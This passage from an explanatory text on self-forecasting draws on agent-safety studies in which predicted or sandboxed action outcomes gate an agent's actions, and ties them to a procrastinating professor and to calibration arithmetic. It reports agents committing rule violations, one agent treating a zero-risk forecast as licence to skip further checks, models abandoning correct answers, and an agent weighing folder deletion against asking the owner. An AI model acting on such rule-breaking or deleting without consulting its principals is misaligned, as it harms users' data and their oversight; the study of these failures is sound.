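The predictions were often poor, which was part of the problem. Overall accuracy can hide this because most actions are safe. Zhao and colleagues found that predictors with high accuracy could still miss many dangerous actions, and that several missed many more when they had to predict further ahead. Predicting several steps ahead requires guessing both what the agent will do next and how its surroundings will respond.

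Zhao and colleagues replaced the content of the predictions to test whether agents used it. The table gives the results for one agent, Qwen3.5-27B, on the computer tasks. In one version, the researchers first ran each action in a sandbox and reported the actual result.

| Arrangement | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Optional predictions | 73.4 | 84.4 |
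| Gate with ordinary predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Gate with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Gate with reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Gate with results from the sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent was about as safe with sandbox results as with ordinary predictions, and slightly safer with irrelevant text. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent, whatever text it is given. The agent scored highest on safety with reversed predictions because it completed hardly any of its work and so had few chances to break a rule.

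The sandbox results raised the safety score by about 8 points compared with no predictions, but violations continued. The sandbox showed only the immediate effect of one action, and an action that is harmless in itself can still lead to a later violation, so the continued violations don't show that the agent ignored a correct warning about its whole course of action. In some runs, though, the agent did use a prediction badly. In one, it took a forecast of zero risk as permission to go ahead without further checks.

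Procrastinate could make the same mistake with a favorable forecast about himself. If his record gives him a 0.64 chance of writing the review, he is right to accept, but he will still have to start on one of the free mornings. If the forecast makes him relax, it will no longer be accurate.

### Correcting a forecast about oneself

Records of past conduct are the best place to start, but a single agent's record is often short. Suppose Procrastinate has delivered three of the four reviews he accepted. Taken alone, this puts p at 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.6. But four reviews are weak evidence, and suppose similar professors deliver only half of theirs. If he gives their record the weight of ten reviews, then

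p = (5 + 3)/(10 + 4) ≈ 0.57,

and he should decline. With 15 deliveries out of 20, the same method gives 20/30, or about 0.67, and he should accept. How much weight to give the other professors is a matter of judgement, and it should depend on how much they resemble him. Fedyk's results suggest a quick alternative for someone with no figures to hand, which is to ask how long a typical colleague would take and use that answer for oneself.

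A planner can also correct a self-forecast by checking how earlier ones turned out. The people in the mall expected about 2.3 times as many visits as gym members made. If someone knows that her own forecasts are too high by the same factor, and she now expects to go 12 times a month, she should plan for about five visits. She should therefore buy the ten-visit pass, although the monthly contract would be much cheaper if she went 12 times.

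For language models, a correction of this kind fixes only part of the problem. If a model predicts that it will never give up a correct answer, adding 15 percentage points to every prediction may bring the average closer to the truth. But the corrected forecast is still the same for every subject, so a developer can't use it to tell which subjects are riskiest. The developer needs measurements of the model's behaviour for that or, failing those, of similar models' behaviour. If neither exists, Blandfort and Pawar recommend showing the model the exact situation and asking what AI agents in general would do.

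The measurements also have to come from the right situations. Blandfort and Pawar observed models in invented scenarios that resembled the tests. On average, the models' behavior there had a correlation of only 0.14 with their behavior in the tests, although it reached 0.56 for a test of serious misconduct by agents. A record also goes out of date when developers retrain the model, much as Procrastinate's would if he changed jobs.

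The correction can change what an agent ought to do. Suppose the agent tidying a company's files estimates that 2 per cent of the folders it wants to delete are still needed, but its log shows that the real figure is 10 per cent. Given the 0.45 chance of a rescue calculated earlier, deleting a folder is worth about 8.8 by the agent's own estimate, which is better than the 6 it would get by asking an attentive owner. With the figure from the log, deleting is worth only about 4, so the agent should ask.
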